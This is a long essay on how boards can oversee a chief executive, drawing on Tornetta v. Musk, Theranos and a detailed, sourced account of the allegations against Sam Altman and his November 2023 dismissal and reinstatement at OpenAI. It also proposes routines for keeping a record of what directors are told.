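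### Musk's ties to Tesla's directors

A court examined similar questions about Tesla, using sworn testimony and the company's own documents. In 2018 Tesla's board offered Elon Musk share options worth up to $55.8 billion if the company met a series of targets for growth and market value. Richard Tornetta, who owned nine shares, sued. In *Tornetta v. Musk* (January 2024), Chancellor Kathaleen McCormick of the Delaware Court of Chancery cancelled the award.

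Musk held only 21.9% of the shares, but McCormick found that he controlled the decision through his shareholding, his role in the company and his ties to the people negotiating with him on Tesla's behalf. Antonio Gracias, a member of the compensation committee, had done business with Musk for two decades and regularly went on holiday with Musk's family. Robyn Denholm, also on the committee, had made most of her wealth from her pay as a Tesla director and called it "life-changing". Todd Maron, the Tesla general counsel who carried messages between Musk and the committee, had been Musk's divorce lawyer. He cried during his deposition while speaking of his admiration for Musk.

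McCormick found that Musk set the timing and proposed the terms, and that the committee hardly bargained. Musk described the process as negotiating against himself. Tesla had called the committee's members independent in the proxy statement, so she held that shareholders had approved the award without knowing the facts.

Tesla's directors had a serious defence of the award. Musk would have received nothing without enormous growth, other shareholders had cast about 73% of their votes in favour, and the company went on to meet the targets. In June 2024, after the ruling had made the directors' ties public, shareholders approved the award again by a similar margin, but McCormick refused to reinstate it on the basis of that vote.

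In December 2025 the Delaware Supreme Court restored the award. The justices held that cancelling it was the wrong remedy because it left Musk unpaid for six years of work. They gave Tornetta $1 in nominal damages. They said their views on liability varied, and they neither endorsed nor overturned McCormick's findings about the directors.

It would be harder for a court to make those findings today. Under Delaware's 2025 amendments, someone in Musk's position would need a third of the votes to count as a controlling stockholder, and he had only 21.9%. The amended law also presumes that a listed company's director is disinterested if the board has found that director independent under exchange rules. The amendments give companies more certainty, but directors now have to look for such ties themselves.

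Checking when directors joined would not have helped much at Tesla either. Gracias joined the board in 2007, the year before Musk became chief executive, so he does not count as co-opted. A useful disclosure form would have covered directors' holidays and joint investments with Musk, and the share of each director's wealth that came from Tesla.

### Rules that help, and what they cost

Who nominates directors probably matters most. Independent directors who joined before the chief executive, or an outside body such as a trust, can do it. The chief executive should see the shortlist and comment on it in writing, but should not be able to remove anyone from it. Someone should record who suggested each name. The drawbacks are that the board may choose a person the executive can't work with, and an outside body may know too few suitable people. The rules also need a way to break deadlocks. For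 example, if a seat stays empty for 90 days, an outsider all the directors agreed on in advance could fill it from the shortlist.

Limiting directors to a single six-year term frees them from having to please anyone to win reappointment. But if the chief executive stays longer than six years, all the other directors will have joined since the chief executive was hired (100% co-option). Term limits also remove directors just as they have learned enough about the company to ask good questions. The limits work better with staggered departures and a formal vote every three or four years on whether the chief executive should continue. That vote gives directors a normal occasion to discuss a change of leader, although an executive approaching it may avoid decisions whose benefits would come only later.

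Independent directors should meet without the chief executive at every board meeting, even when they have nothing to discuss. If they meet alone only when they are worried, calling the meeting will start a rumour. Half an hour is usually enough. The chair should tell the chief executive the same day what the directors want to know, because secrecy makes both sides suspicious. The directors can also agree that when anyone reports a colleague's view about removing someone, they will ring that colleague before acting on it. A call takes a few minutes, and one might have cleared up the dispute over Toner sooner.

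A company's general counsel usually reports to the chief executive, which makes it hard for the counsel to advise on a conflict between the executive and the board. Directors need their own law firm, which they choose and can pay without management's approval. At a large AI company, they could also use two or three staff of their own to read technical reports and check for anything management has left out. An AI system could do some of this reading if the executive does not control it. The directors' staff could become a second bureaucracy that slows decisions and looks for problems to justify its existence. A fixed budget and a yearly review would limit this risk.

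Technical expertise is the hardest quality to combine with independence. Most people who understand the newest AI systems have worked at one of a few companies, own shares in one or hope to be hired by one. Christiano, for example, ran a research team at OpenAI before he joined the foundation's board. Vélez and Vince have experience of running large banks, which is valuable to a company that spends so much money, but they will need others to explain whether a safety test was sound. A board could reserve two or three seats for technical experts, accept that some will have old ties, and have them disclose those ties and stay out of related votes.

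Directors' pay can also affect their independence. Low pay limits the choice to people who are already rich, while shares that could make a director's fortune are a reason to avoid a fight with the executive. A good cash fee that the director could comfortably live without is usually safer, though it gives directors less of the stake in the company's success that shareholders like them to have.

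## Getting true information and building a record

Even independent directors can't oversee a chief executive who is their only source of information. Most directors have other jobs and give the company a few days each quarter. Staff who report to the chief executive write the board papers. If the papers leave out a failed safety test, a sceptical director will probably still approve the product.

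Asking tougher questions in meetings helps less than one might expect, because executives know roughly which answers the directors could check. An executive who wanted to mislead the board would make sure those answers were right. Directors need some information that doesn't come through the executive. They don't have to check everything, as long as the executive can't predict what they will check.

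### How small deceptions escape notice

An executive can mislead a board through a series of small deceptions. Suppose the executive tells the head of research that she will run a project, tells the head of engineering that he will, and tells the directors that both are happy. Each listener has heard something plausible and has no reason to compare it with what the others heard. If two of them do notice a conflict, they will probably assume it was a misunderstanding. The next conflict may come months later and involve different people, who also accept the first explanation they get.

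Altman's critics describe this kind of pattern at OpenAI. The New Yorker's investigation, which thezvi quotes at length, found no single piece of conclusive evidence in the documents that Dario Amodei and Ilya Sutskever had compiled. The alleged incidents included offering two people the same job and telling contradictory stories about who would appear on a live stream, either of which most people would dismiss as minor.

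An honest executive can also tell different people different things. Someone who hates conflict may agree with whoever is in the room, then have second thoughts and forget to tell anyone. *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports that Sutskever and Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, had complained about Altman's conflict-averse management. Directors can't rely on what they hear in either case, but a deputy who writes down every decision would help a muddled executive much more than a dishonest one.

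### What Altman's directors say he kept from them

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Helen Toner, then a director, said in 2024 that the board learned about it on Twitter (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). She later repeated this under oath, and said it hadn't surprised her because she was used to the board not knowing much, according to live coverage of the trial of Musk's lawsuit (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026). Shivon Zilis, also a director in 2022, testified that the whole board had voiced "extreme concern" about the lack of communication. Her ties to Musk give her a reason to help his case, but she had sent Altman a kind message after his dismissal.

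Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board after the dismissal, replied to Toner in The Economist in 2024. They wrote that OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research project, using a model that had been available for more than eight months. So the two sides mainly disagree about whether Altman should have realised the release was important enough to tell the directors about. Few people expected ChatGPT to become so popular, which makes his silence easier to excuse.

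The Verge (2026) lists Altman's stake in the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in young AI companies, among the alleged omissions. Toner said Altman had not told the board that he owned the fund, even though he presented himself as a director with no financial interest in OpenAI. Altman testified that he held the controlling position temporarily and never received any money from it. Lopatto reported that Altman said he was the only senior executive without OpenAI shares, and that anyone else in that position would have faced a tax problem. OpenAI transferred control of the fund in 2024. Altman's explanation makes self-enrichment less likely, but he could easily have told the directors about the arrangement.

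The dispute over safety approvals should be easier to settle because there are documents. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2025 that Altman had told directors a safety panel had approved three enhancements to GPT-4. Toner asked for the paperwork and found that the panel had approved only one. Altman denies misleading the board. One such mistake proves little, since an executive can confuse "submitted" with "approved", but Toner caught it only because she asked to see the documents.

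The directors found out about another lapse by chance. As Tasha McCauley left a board meeting, an employee asked her whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Microsoft had released an early version of the technology there without completing a required safety review. Microsoft first denied this to the New York Times in 2024, then confirmed that a small test of its Bing search engine had used an early version of what became GPT-4, and said the safety panel had approved the test afterwards. The New Yorker reported that Altman had not mentioned the release during many hours of briefings. But Microsoft ran the test, so a director would need to find out when Altman heard about it before blaming him for not reporting it.

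### Murati's testimony

Murati's sworn evidence is harder to dismiss than most because she wanted Altman to remain chief executive and pressed the directors for a fuller justification of his dismissal. In a recorded deposition, she said he would tell one person one thing and another person "completely the opposite", according to The Standard's *In OpenAI trial former technology chief says Altman sowed chaos*. She also said that he had at times deceived her and had set executives against one another.

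One of Murati's examples concerned GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI announced in November 2023. She testified that Altman had told her the legal department did not think the model needed to go before the safety panel (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*). She checked with Jason Kwon, a senior OpenAI lawyer, and his account did not match Altman's. Altman may have taken a casual remark from Kwon as clearance. A director could have tested this by asking each man separately what Kwon had said and when.

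Murati now runs a competing AI company, so she has a commercial interest in the matter. She also testified that problems persisted after Altman's return, including slow decisions and a habit of telling people what they wanted to hear. These complaints concern management as much as honesty, and a board could reasonably believe all of them and still keep him.

### Amodei's notes on the Microsoft deal

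Amodei's notes go back to 2019, when he was a senior researcher at OpenAI and the company was negotiating its first investment from Microsoft. OpenAI's charter promised that if another safety-conscious project came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing and help it. Amodei gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands with this promise at the top, and Altman agreed to preserve it. As the deal was closing in June, Amodei found a provision that let Microsoft block OpenAI from merging with anyone. By his account, Altman denied that the provision existed, even after Amodei read it aloud, until a colleague confirmed it directly to Altman. Altman told the New Yorker that he doesn't remember this.

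The notes describe a later meeting in which Altman told Amodei and his sister Daniela that a senior executive had accused them of plotting a coup. Daniela brought in the executive, who denied making the accusation. Someone briefed on the exchange said Altman then denied having made the claim. Altman said he recalled it differently and had accused the Amodeis only of "political behavior".

Notes made at the time are usually better evidence than memories years later, but the person who writes them still chooses what to include. Amodei was also in a struggle for influence. Sutskever later testified that Amodei had wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Greg Brockman fired, and that Altman should have refused outright. Amodei now runs Anthropic, so he gains if people distrust OpenAI. A director could check his account by reading the successive drafts of the Microsoft contract and speaking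 to the colleague who confirmed the provision.

### Where Sutskever's memo came from

Sutskever's 52-page memo for the independent directors began by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and setting them against each other. When questioned about the memo under oath on 1 October 2025, Sutskever said he had thought it appropriate to dismiss Altman. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, the independent directors asked him for supporting screenshots after he raised his concerns with them, and he got "most or all" of them from Murati.

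OpenAI's lawyer took Sutskever through several of the claims and asked whom he had spoken to. Sutskever had not asked any of the people in the last column.

| Subject of the claim | Where Sutskever got it | Who could have confirmed or denied it |
|---|---|---|
| Y Combinator pushing Altman out for similar behaviour | Murati, repeating a conversation with Brad Lightcap, another executive | Lightcap |
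| Why Brockman had left an earlier job at Stripe, a payments company | Murati | Brockman |
| Altman misreporting Kwon's view on GPT-4 Turbo's safety review | Murati, with screenshots | Kwon |
| Altman retaliating against Murati for her feedback | Murati's material, including her written review of Altman | Diane Yoon, who had attended their meetings |

Sutskever said it hadn't occurred to him to ask, because he fully believed Murati. He did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the safety panel, or whether Altman had wanted it to. He did have some first-hand evidence. He said Altman had told him and the researcher Jakub Pachocki conflicting things about how the company would be run.

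The memo still has some value, because a genuine message from Altman is evidence of what he wrote, whoever passes it on. But Murati chose most of the messages, so a reader would need the rest of each conversation to know whether they were representative. Sutskever suggested in the memo that the directors speak to certain people, but he did not discuss following this up with them and did not know whether anyone had.

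He testified that he had not since learned facts that changed his view, but had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". He said second-hand information should lead to further investigation. His own interests could bias him for or against OpenAI. He runs a competing AI company, but he still had a financial stake in OpenAI and thought it was probably paying his legal fees.

### Altman's reply and the outside review

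At the trial, Musk's lawyer told Altman that Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley had all testified that he lied to or misled them. Altman disagreed, attributing his dismissal to miscommunication and a breakdown in trust, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026), and called himself "an honest and trustworthy businessperson". His lawyers complained of "a parade of unsubstantiated allegations", Tech Brew reported. Some colleagues also defend him. Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, predicted that history would find Altman "no more flawed than anyone" (quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI*). Achiam had recently criticised some of OpenAI's legal tactics, so he was willing to disagree with the company in public.

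After Altman's return, the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review what had happened. Fortune (2024) reported that the firm examined 30,000 documents and that current and former directors cooperated. In its summary of the findings, OpenAI said that the old board had acted within its discretion but had not conducted a full inquiry or given Altman a chance to respond. It also said that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

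That conclusion does not settle whether Altman's statements were true, because a board may keep an executive who misled it. The public has only OpenAI's summary. The New Yorker reported that the firm had briefed directors orally and released no report. Altman said he believed that every director who joined after his return had received the briefing. A person with direct knowledge called that an outright lie. A written report would have let new directors read the evidence themselves and avoided the dispute over who was briefed.

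### Altman's outside investments

Some of the directors who dismissed Altman felt they knew too little about his investments to tell who would gain from the deals he proposed. The new board set up an audit committee to review conflicts and adopted a stricter policy, but never published the policy's details. In April 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported, in an article that Mint republished, that the problem persisted.

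Altman is one of the largest investors in Helion, a company trying to generate electricity from nuclear fusion, and put $375 million into it in 2021. According to the report, he recently proposed that OpenAI invest about $500 million in Helion at a valuation of roughly $35 billion, up from $5.4 billion in January 2025. Employees doubted that the technology would work. Some stayed out of the Slack channel about the deal because they feared a court might one day read their comments.

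OpenAI turned the investment down, which suggests that somebody there could refuse Altman. But it still contracted for the right to buy up to 50 gigawatts of Helion's electricity by 2035. Helion cited the contract while raising $250 million from other investors at a $15 billion valuation, so Altman's stake could gain value even though OpenAI had bought no shares.

The Journal also reported that Altman had sought OpenAI's backing for Stoke Space, a rocket company in which his family office holds shares. He had also asked SoftBank to invest in Helion while SoftBank was negotiating a $40 billion investment in OpenAI. An investor in that position might find it hard to refuse. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) also covers OpenAI's dealings with Stripe and the chipmaker Cerebras, in which Altman holds stakes.

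Altman testified that he had fully disclosed his conflicts and withdrawn from decisions where appropriate. He took no part in OpenAI's decisions about Helion, and left Helion's board in March 2026. Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, told the Journal that he saw every day why Altman was "so uniquely qualified" to lead the company. Some shareholders had privately suggested that Taylor replace Altman, so Taylor had no obvious personal reason to praise him. But his statement is about Altman's leadership, and outsiders still cannot check how the board handled these deals.

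A chief executive who stays out of the final vote only partly solves the problem, because employees know what he wants and that he will still be their boss afterwards. The reports led to an inquiry by the House Oversight Committee, and Republican state attorneys general called for a review by the securities regulator, but neither step is a finding of wrongdoing.

### Ten witnesses, or one witness ten times

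Complaints add up only if they come from different sources. Suppose a director initially sees a 10% chance that the chief executive habitually misleads the board, which is odds of 1 to 9, and that a certain kind of complaint is twice as likely to arise if the executive does this as if not. Each independent complaint then doubles the odds. Hearing the same complaint from people who know only what the original witness told them adds nothing.

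| What the director hears | Odds | Director's new belief |
|---|---|---|
| One complaint | 2 to 9 | 18% |
| Ten complaints that trace back to one witness | 2 to 9 | 18% |
| Ten complaints that trace back to three independent witnesses | 8 to 9 | 47% |
| Ten complaints from ten independent witnesses | 1,024 to 9 | 99% |

If ten directors had each heard a different complaint and kept it to themselves, each would be only 18% sure that something was wrong and would reasonably do nothing, but if they shared what they knew, they would be almost certain.

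The numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on how strongly each complaint suggests deceit. Any large company has unhappy staff, so a director who looks for complaints will find some. If each complaint were only 1.2 times as likely under a deceitful executive as under an honest one, ten independent complaints would raise the director's belief to just 41%. Directors should also count the people who worked closely with the executive and saw nothing wrong.

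Much of Sutskever's memo belongs near the second row of the table, although original messages deserve more weight than retold stories. The public record on Altman has more sources. Amodei's notes, Toner's request for paperwork and Murati's check with Kwon began with different people at different times. But several of the accusers worked closely together and now run competitors, so nobody should count each accuser as a separate witness. A director can work out which accounts are independent by asking everyone what they saw themselves, what they heard from others, and from whom.

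### Theranos

The directors of Theranos, a blood-testing start-up, were far more eminent than OpenAI's. They included the former secretaries of state Henry Kissinger and George Shultz, the former defence secretary William Perry and General James Mattis. Few knew much about laboratory testing. Elizabeth Holmes, the founder and chief executive, claimed that the company's own device could run a wide range of tests on a few drops of blood, but Theranos ran most of its tests on machines made by other companies. Mattis testified at her trial that he hadn't known this.

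Shultz's grandson Tyler worked at Theranos and warned him in 2014 that the technology was unreliable, but Shultz believed Holmes. The directors could have checked the warning cheaply by sending samples from the same patients to Theranos and an ordinary laboratory and comparing the results. Holmes held nearly all the votes, so they could not have forced her out, but they could have resigned or gone to the regulators. In 2022 a jury convicted her of defrauding investors. No court has found that Altman committed fraud, and the comparison here is between the boards.

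### Keeping a record

A board should set up these routines while it still trusts the chief executive. Starting them during a dispute looks like building a case against the chief executive, and some of the evidence may be gone by then.

1. **Talk to staff directly.** Each quarter, two directors should meet five or six people whom the directors have chosen, without their managers. They should include someone who works on safety, someone from finance and someone who is leaving. Some staff will use these meetings to attack rivals, so the directors should listen and ask for documents but not give instructions. They should also read the company's exit agreements. OpenAI's once threatened departing staff with the loss of shares they had already earned if they criticised the company. Altman said that OpenAI had never taken anyone's shares this way, and that he had not known about the provision but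 should have.
2. **Ask for original documents.** At each meeting, pick two or three of the executive's statements and request the test report, signed contract or bank record behind them. OpenAI's safety committee is well placed to do this. According to the California Attorney General (2025), it has authority to oversee and review the safety practices used in developing and releasing models.
3. **Keep one dated log.** The board's own lawyer should record important statements to directors, who heard them and what later happened. The log must include statements that proved true, because a list of failures alone would make anyone look like a liar.
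4. **Preserve messages.** Directors should discuss company business only on accounts that keep copies, and should store sensitive files with their own law firm. Sutskever sent his memo by disappearing email because he feared a leak. The fear was understandable, but a board may need to prove years later what it had read.
5. **Track conflicts deal by deal.** A yearly list of investments is not enough. Before the company negotiates with a business in which the executive has a stake, the executive should tell the board in writing who first suggested the deal and how much the stake could gain. The staff who assess the deal should report to independent directors, who should also approve any request by the executive for the company's investors or suppliers to back that business.
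6. **Let the executive answer.** Give the executive the specific statements and documents, with a few days to reply, and put the reply in the log.

An entry in the log might look like this invented one:

| Date | Statement | Document | Outcome | Executive's reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March | Told the full board that a model had passed all its safety tests | Report of 27 February: nine of ten passed | A director obtained the report on 12 March | The tenth test was faulty and the model passed a rerun on 2 March; the lawyer confirmed this from the test records |

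One such entry is no reason to distrust anyone. But if the log held six in a year, and the records did not support four of the replies, the directors would have a pattern they could raise with the executive.

The log should also cover public promises. In July 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control future, more capable AI. Four people who worked on or with the team told the New Yorker that it got between 1% and 2%. The researchers believed OpenAI was saving better hardware for work that made money, which the company disputes. By asking for the usage figures every quarter, a director could have learned within months whether OpenAI was keeping its promise.

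Directors should check the minutes too. According to the New Yorker, Holden Karnofsky, then an OpenAI director, voted against the company's capped-profit structure, but the minutes recorded an abstention, apparently without his consent. OpenAI says several employees remember him abstaining. Karnofsky has a tie to a competitor, as he is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. If each director confirmed their own votes in writing within a week of every meeting, disputes like this would be rare.

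People write less when they expect a court to read it, as the employees who avoided the Helion channel show, and keeping records may make directors more guarded too. A board can reduce this effect by logging only factual statements, not opinions or half-formed ideas. Staff who are afraid to write something down should be able to tell the board's lawyer in person.

Giving the executive a chance to answer also carries a risk. Sutskever withheld the memo from Altman because he thought that if Altman learned of the directors' discussions, he would "find a way to make them disappear". Directors can reduce this risk by copying the documents and interviewing the main witnesses first, then hearing the executive within a week. They can withhold the witnesses' names, but they must describe the incidents in enough detail for the executive to respond. If the executive has a good explanation, the directors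 need to hear it before they vote.

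## Removing a chief executive: OpenAI in November 2023

OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman without first hearing his side. Four of the six signed the decision on Thursday 16 November 2023 and announced it the next day. By the following Tuesday night they had agreed to take him back. No court had intervened, and nobody had the votes to overrule them, so the case helps show what a board needs besides legal power.

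Much of the detail comes from the trial of Musk's lawsuit, where several people involved in Altman's removal had to testify under oath and messages they had sent at the time came out. The judge adopted the advisory jury's verdict against Musk and dismissed his claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. The jurors did not have to decide whether the board was right about Altman.

### From Thursday to Tuesday

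Four of the board's six members voted to dismiss Altman: Ilya Sutskever and the three outside directors, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. The other two members were Altman himself and Greg Brockman. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, report Toner's testimony that there was "no one single cause". She described a pattern of behaviour related to Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, and said one starting point was when Sutskever confided his concerns.

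The four directors had not been allies for long. Sutskever said in his deposition that he had not dealt with Toner or McCauley very often before then. He had found Toner's October paper "not far from obviously inappropriate", had talked to Altman about whether she should leave the board, and had supported her removal at least once. A few weeks later he and Toner voted together to remove Altman.

On Thursday evening the directors asked Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, to become interim chief executive. At about noon on Friday, Pacific time, they told Altman on a video call that he was fired. They also removed Brockman from the board but hoped he would stay as an employee. He resigned that evening, and three senior researchers soon followed. In a short public post, the board said that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", but it gave no examples.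 Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, learned of the decision minutes before the public did.

Executives warned the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. As Sutskever remembers the meeting, Toner replied that letting the company be destroyed would be consistent with the mission. He testified that he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but that for him the answer at the time was "definitely" no.

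That weekend the board also discussed merging with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken over the combined company. Sutskever did not know whether Toner had contacted Anthropic or Anthropic had contacted her. He remembered Dario and Daniela Amodei expressing excitement on a call but raising practical obstacles, and he said the talks ended very quickly. He was "very unhappy" about the idea, but recalled that the other directors were much more open to it and that Toner was the most supportive. Journalists reported at the time that the board had approached Anthropic and that Dario Amodei had turned it down. Whoever began them, the talks were a serious misjudgement. Directors who had just dismissed a chief executive over trust were considering handing his company to a competitor run by people who had left after falling out with him, which gave any employee who heard of it a new reason to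 want Altman back.

On Sunday Altman came to the office on a visitor's badge to negotiate. He and Murati exchanged 78 text messages between that evening and Monday morning. In a text exchange from the crisis that became famous at the trial, he asked whether things were "directionally good or bad", and she replied, "Sam this is very bad." The talks failed, and late on Sunday night the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, who became OpenAI's third chief executive in three days. Within hours Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research group at Microsoft and that their colleagues could join them.

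On Monday OpenAI employees published a letter saying they might leave for Microsoft unless every director resigned, the company appointed new independent directors, and Altman and Brockman came back. About 500 people had signed by morning, and more than 700 of roughly 770 employees had signed by evening. Murati and Sutskever both signed, and Sutskever wrote publicly that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions.

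The two sides reached a deal late on Tuesday. Altman would return as chief executive and Brockman as an employee, but neither regained his board seat. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board and D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, took the third seat. The two sides also agreed to an independent inquiry. Microsoft later received a seat as a non-voting observer.

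### Why the dismissal did not hold

The outside directors never lost their legal power. Even after Sutskever changed sides, they had three of the board's four remaining votes, and because OpenAI's parent was a nonprofit, no shareholder could replace them. They could have refused every demand and kept Altman out permanently, but they could not force employees to stay.

OpenAI could lose its staff, money and computing power, and Microsoft was central to all three. Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion, supplied the servers on which OpenAI trained its models, and had the right to use OpenAI's technology in its own products, as Antena 3's *Dezvăluiri din interiorul OpenAI în procesul lui Elon Musk cu Sam Altman* explains. A group of OpenAI's researchers could therefore have resumed similar work at Microsoft faster than at almost any other company. Microsoft's chief technology officer also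 promised OpenAI's staff jobs with matching pay.

That offer changed each employee's decision. On Friday, anyone who resigned in protest risked giving up a well-paid job when few others might follow. By Monday, employees had another job waiting and could see how many colleagues had signed. As that number grew, staying became the greater risk, because those who stayed might be left with nearly worthless shares in an almost empty company. Someone with no strong view of Altman could sensibly sign for that reason alone.

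In November 2023, investors led by the venture firm Thrive Capital were preparing to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, roughly three times its valuation earlier that year. The dismissal put this sale in doubt.

The directors' only leverage was that nobody else could lawfully appoint their successors, so Altman's supporters needed their agreement to get OpenAI back intact. This probably explains why the outgoing directors won concessions despite their weak position. D'Angelo kept his seat even though the staff had demanded that the whole board resign, and Altman had to accept an inquiry and a board he did not sit on. A board in a similar position should work out what the other side still needs from it before agreeing to anything.

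### The board's choices and their costs

The directors kept their plan secret because, as Toner said on a podcast in 2024, they believed Altman would do everything in his power to undermine them if he had any warning. They had some grounds for this fear, since they already suspected that he had misreported McCauley's opinion to get Toner off the board. But secrecy made it hard to check the evidence, because a question to the wrong person could have alerted him. It also kept the directors from learning how staff would react. Sutskever, who had worked with the staff for years, testified that he had not expected them to feel strongly either way.

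The directors kept their plan secret for weeks, so they probably had more time than they used. Sutskever called the process "rushed" and blamed the directors' inexperience in board matters. A few more days would have let them prepare a successor and write a proper explanation. But waiting was also risky, because they needed all four votes and one of the four had recently favoured removing another.

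Murati was an obvious choice for interim chief executive, because she ran much of the company and had supplied many of the documents behind Sutskever's memo. But she wanted Altman to stay, so the board had put someone who disagreed with its decision in charge of carrying it out. The directors seem to have assumed that someone with her complaints would support the dismissal. As interim chief executive, she stayed in close contact with Nadella, whom she called a "voice of reason", and supported efforts to bring Altman back.

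*Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* gives a more complicated account, in which Murati privately supported the dismissal at first while discussing Altman's return with him. She may have changed her mind, or told each side what it hoped to hear during a frightening week. Either way, the directors should have asked her before Thursday whether she agreed with the decision, what she would tell staff, and whether she would stay if half of them threatened to leave.

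Shear had no such history with Altman, but he also had no following at OpenAI, and he arrived when the crisis was nearly over. He said he would hire an investigator to produce a full report within 30 days. If the board had announced the investigation on Friday, with Shear or someone like him already in place, staff might have been more willing to wait.

The directors had understandable reasons for saying so little about why they dismissed Altman. A detailed accusation could have led to a defamation suit, and their lawyers reportedly advised them not to argue in public. Details might also have exposed Murati as a source while she was running the company for them. Their silence left Altman's supporters free to explain the dismissal themselves. On Saturday OpenAI's chief operating officer told staff that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in communication and had nothing to do with malfeasance.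 *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises an account by the reporter Keach Hagey, concludes that the directors distrusted Altman but failed to persuade executives and employees that he should go.

The directors did have an example they could have shared without exposing anyone, in the paperwork Toner had obtained on the GPT-4 safety approvals. On Friday afternoon they could have shown it to about ten senior people, along with their account of what Altman had told them, and promised to hear his reply. Some of those people would have thought it a poor reason to dismiss a successful chief executive. But they would have been arguing about a fact, and the directors would have learned whether their case convinced anyone outside their own group.

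OpenAI's investors had no vote on the chief executive, and the nonprofit board did not have to consult them. Several were close to Altman and might have warned him, so the board gave Microsoft almost no notice. Nadella had to decide what to do while Microsoft's shares were falling. His first public statement on Friday supported Murati and the partnership. By Sunday night he was hiring Altman, which suggests that Microsoft mainly wanted to keep the talent and might have accepted another leader who could retain it. The directors could have called Nadella an hour before the announcement, with Murati or Shear on the call, and asked him to promise publicly to keep the servers running. An hour is probably too short for anyone to organise resistance but long enough to show a large supplier that the board takes it seriously.

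The directors also came under legal pressure once the dismissal was public. According to Fortune (2023), Toner said a lawyer for OpenAI told her she would breach her fiduciary duties if she did not resign at once, because the company might collapse. That advice was doubtful, because a nonprofit's charitable purpose can differ from the survival of its business. Directors who had already hired their own law firm could have checked the advice within minutes.

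Anyone copying the method should also check the company's rules. Under Delaware's default rule for corporate boards, directors can act without a meeting only if all of them sign the decision. If the chief executive is a director, the board may therefore have to call a meeting that the executive has a right to attend, and take that into account when planning how to keep the removal secret.

### Accountability, mishandling or money

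Altman's critics think the directors caught him misleading them, and that he escaped accountability by using his influence over staff and investors to defeat them. The pseudonymous writer Gwern, whom Willison (2023) quoted the day after the deal, argued that Altman had tried to expel Toner to gain a temporary majority, which he could have used to appoint friendly directors and control the board permanently. This was possible in principle, since each new director would have had a vote on the next one. But the majority would have depended on Sutskever, who already wanted to replace Altman. A person familiar with Altman's view denied that he was trying to manipulate the board.

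Altman's defenders say that an inexperienced board mishandled the dismissal of a leader whom the staff valued. Murati is the strongest witness for this view because she agreed with so much of the criticism of Altman. She testified that OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026), and that the handling of the dismissal "caused complete and utter chaos", according to Financial Express' *‘My concern with Sam was…’*. Antena 3 reports that she feared losing researchers to Google DeepMind and Musk's xAI, and tried to keep them by rallying staff around OpenAI's biggest partners. She could therefore believe that Altman had deceived her and still think the company was safer with him in charge.

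Sutskever signed the letter for a similar reason. He testified that he was trying to keep the company from being destroyed. His signature is therefore weak evidence of whether the accusations were true, though people at the time took it as an admission that they were false.

More than 90% of the staff signed the letter, which is hard to dismiss. Many had worked with Altman for years and knew him better than the outside directors did. But they signed in public, without seeing Sutskever's memo, and often at the urging of colleagues. Toner has said that staff heard only two options: Altman's return with a new board, or the end of the company. Some may have signed freely but still wanted a third option.

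Employees' silence is also weak evidence. Fortune describes OpenAI's restrictive exit agreements as a key reason so few spoke up in the following months. The agreements applied to people leaving the company, so they cannot explain why current employees signed the letter.

A third explanation is that employees were protecting their money. This fits the timing, because the share sale was weeks away and depended on a functioning company. It also fits Microsoft's promise to match their pay. But employees who sincerely admired Altman, or feared losing years of their own research, would have behaved the same way, so their motives cannot be inferred from the signatures. Sutskever said he was not worried that weekend about losing his equity, and his lawyer did not let him say how much it was worth. A better test would compare people who had a lot of stock with recent hires who had almost none. Nobody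 has published such a comparison, and because nearly everyone signed, there may be too few refusals to learn much from it.

More than one of these explanations can be right, because they cover different parts of the story. The board's mistakes and the staff's incentives largely explain why the decision was reversed so quickly, but they do not show whether Altman misled his directors. The test of capture is whether the overseers could still remove him afterwards, and that week they could not do so without wrecking the company. Taylor's board had some advantages over its predecessor, including more experience and better relations with investors. But any director who later considered dismissing Altman would remember what happened to the four directors who tried in November 2023.

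In a podcast interview in November 2026, reported by Infobae, Toner said she would "of course" make the same decision again and that the directors had known it would be painful. OpenAI's review had found that they did not expect to destabilise the company. These accounts are compatible if the directors expected a few bad weeks for themselves but not a walkout. Toner added that people are in serious trouble if their hopes for the future depend on one person being trustworthy, and she argued for structures that involve more people. Sutskever is more pessimistic. He testified that whoever ends up in charge of AGI will most likely be skilled at using power, and that choosing that person will resemble choosing between politicians.

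### The WilmerHale review

The outgoing directors made an inquiry a condition of their departure, Ronan Farrow of the New Yorker said in the interview *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth*. On 8 December 2023 a special committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale. Three months later OpenAI announced that the review was complete. The firm had interviewed dozens of people, including former directors, executives and the old board's advisers. Sutskever testified that it interviewed him.

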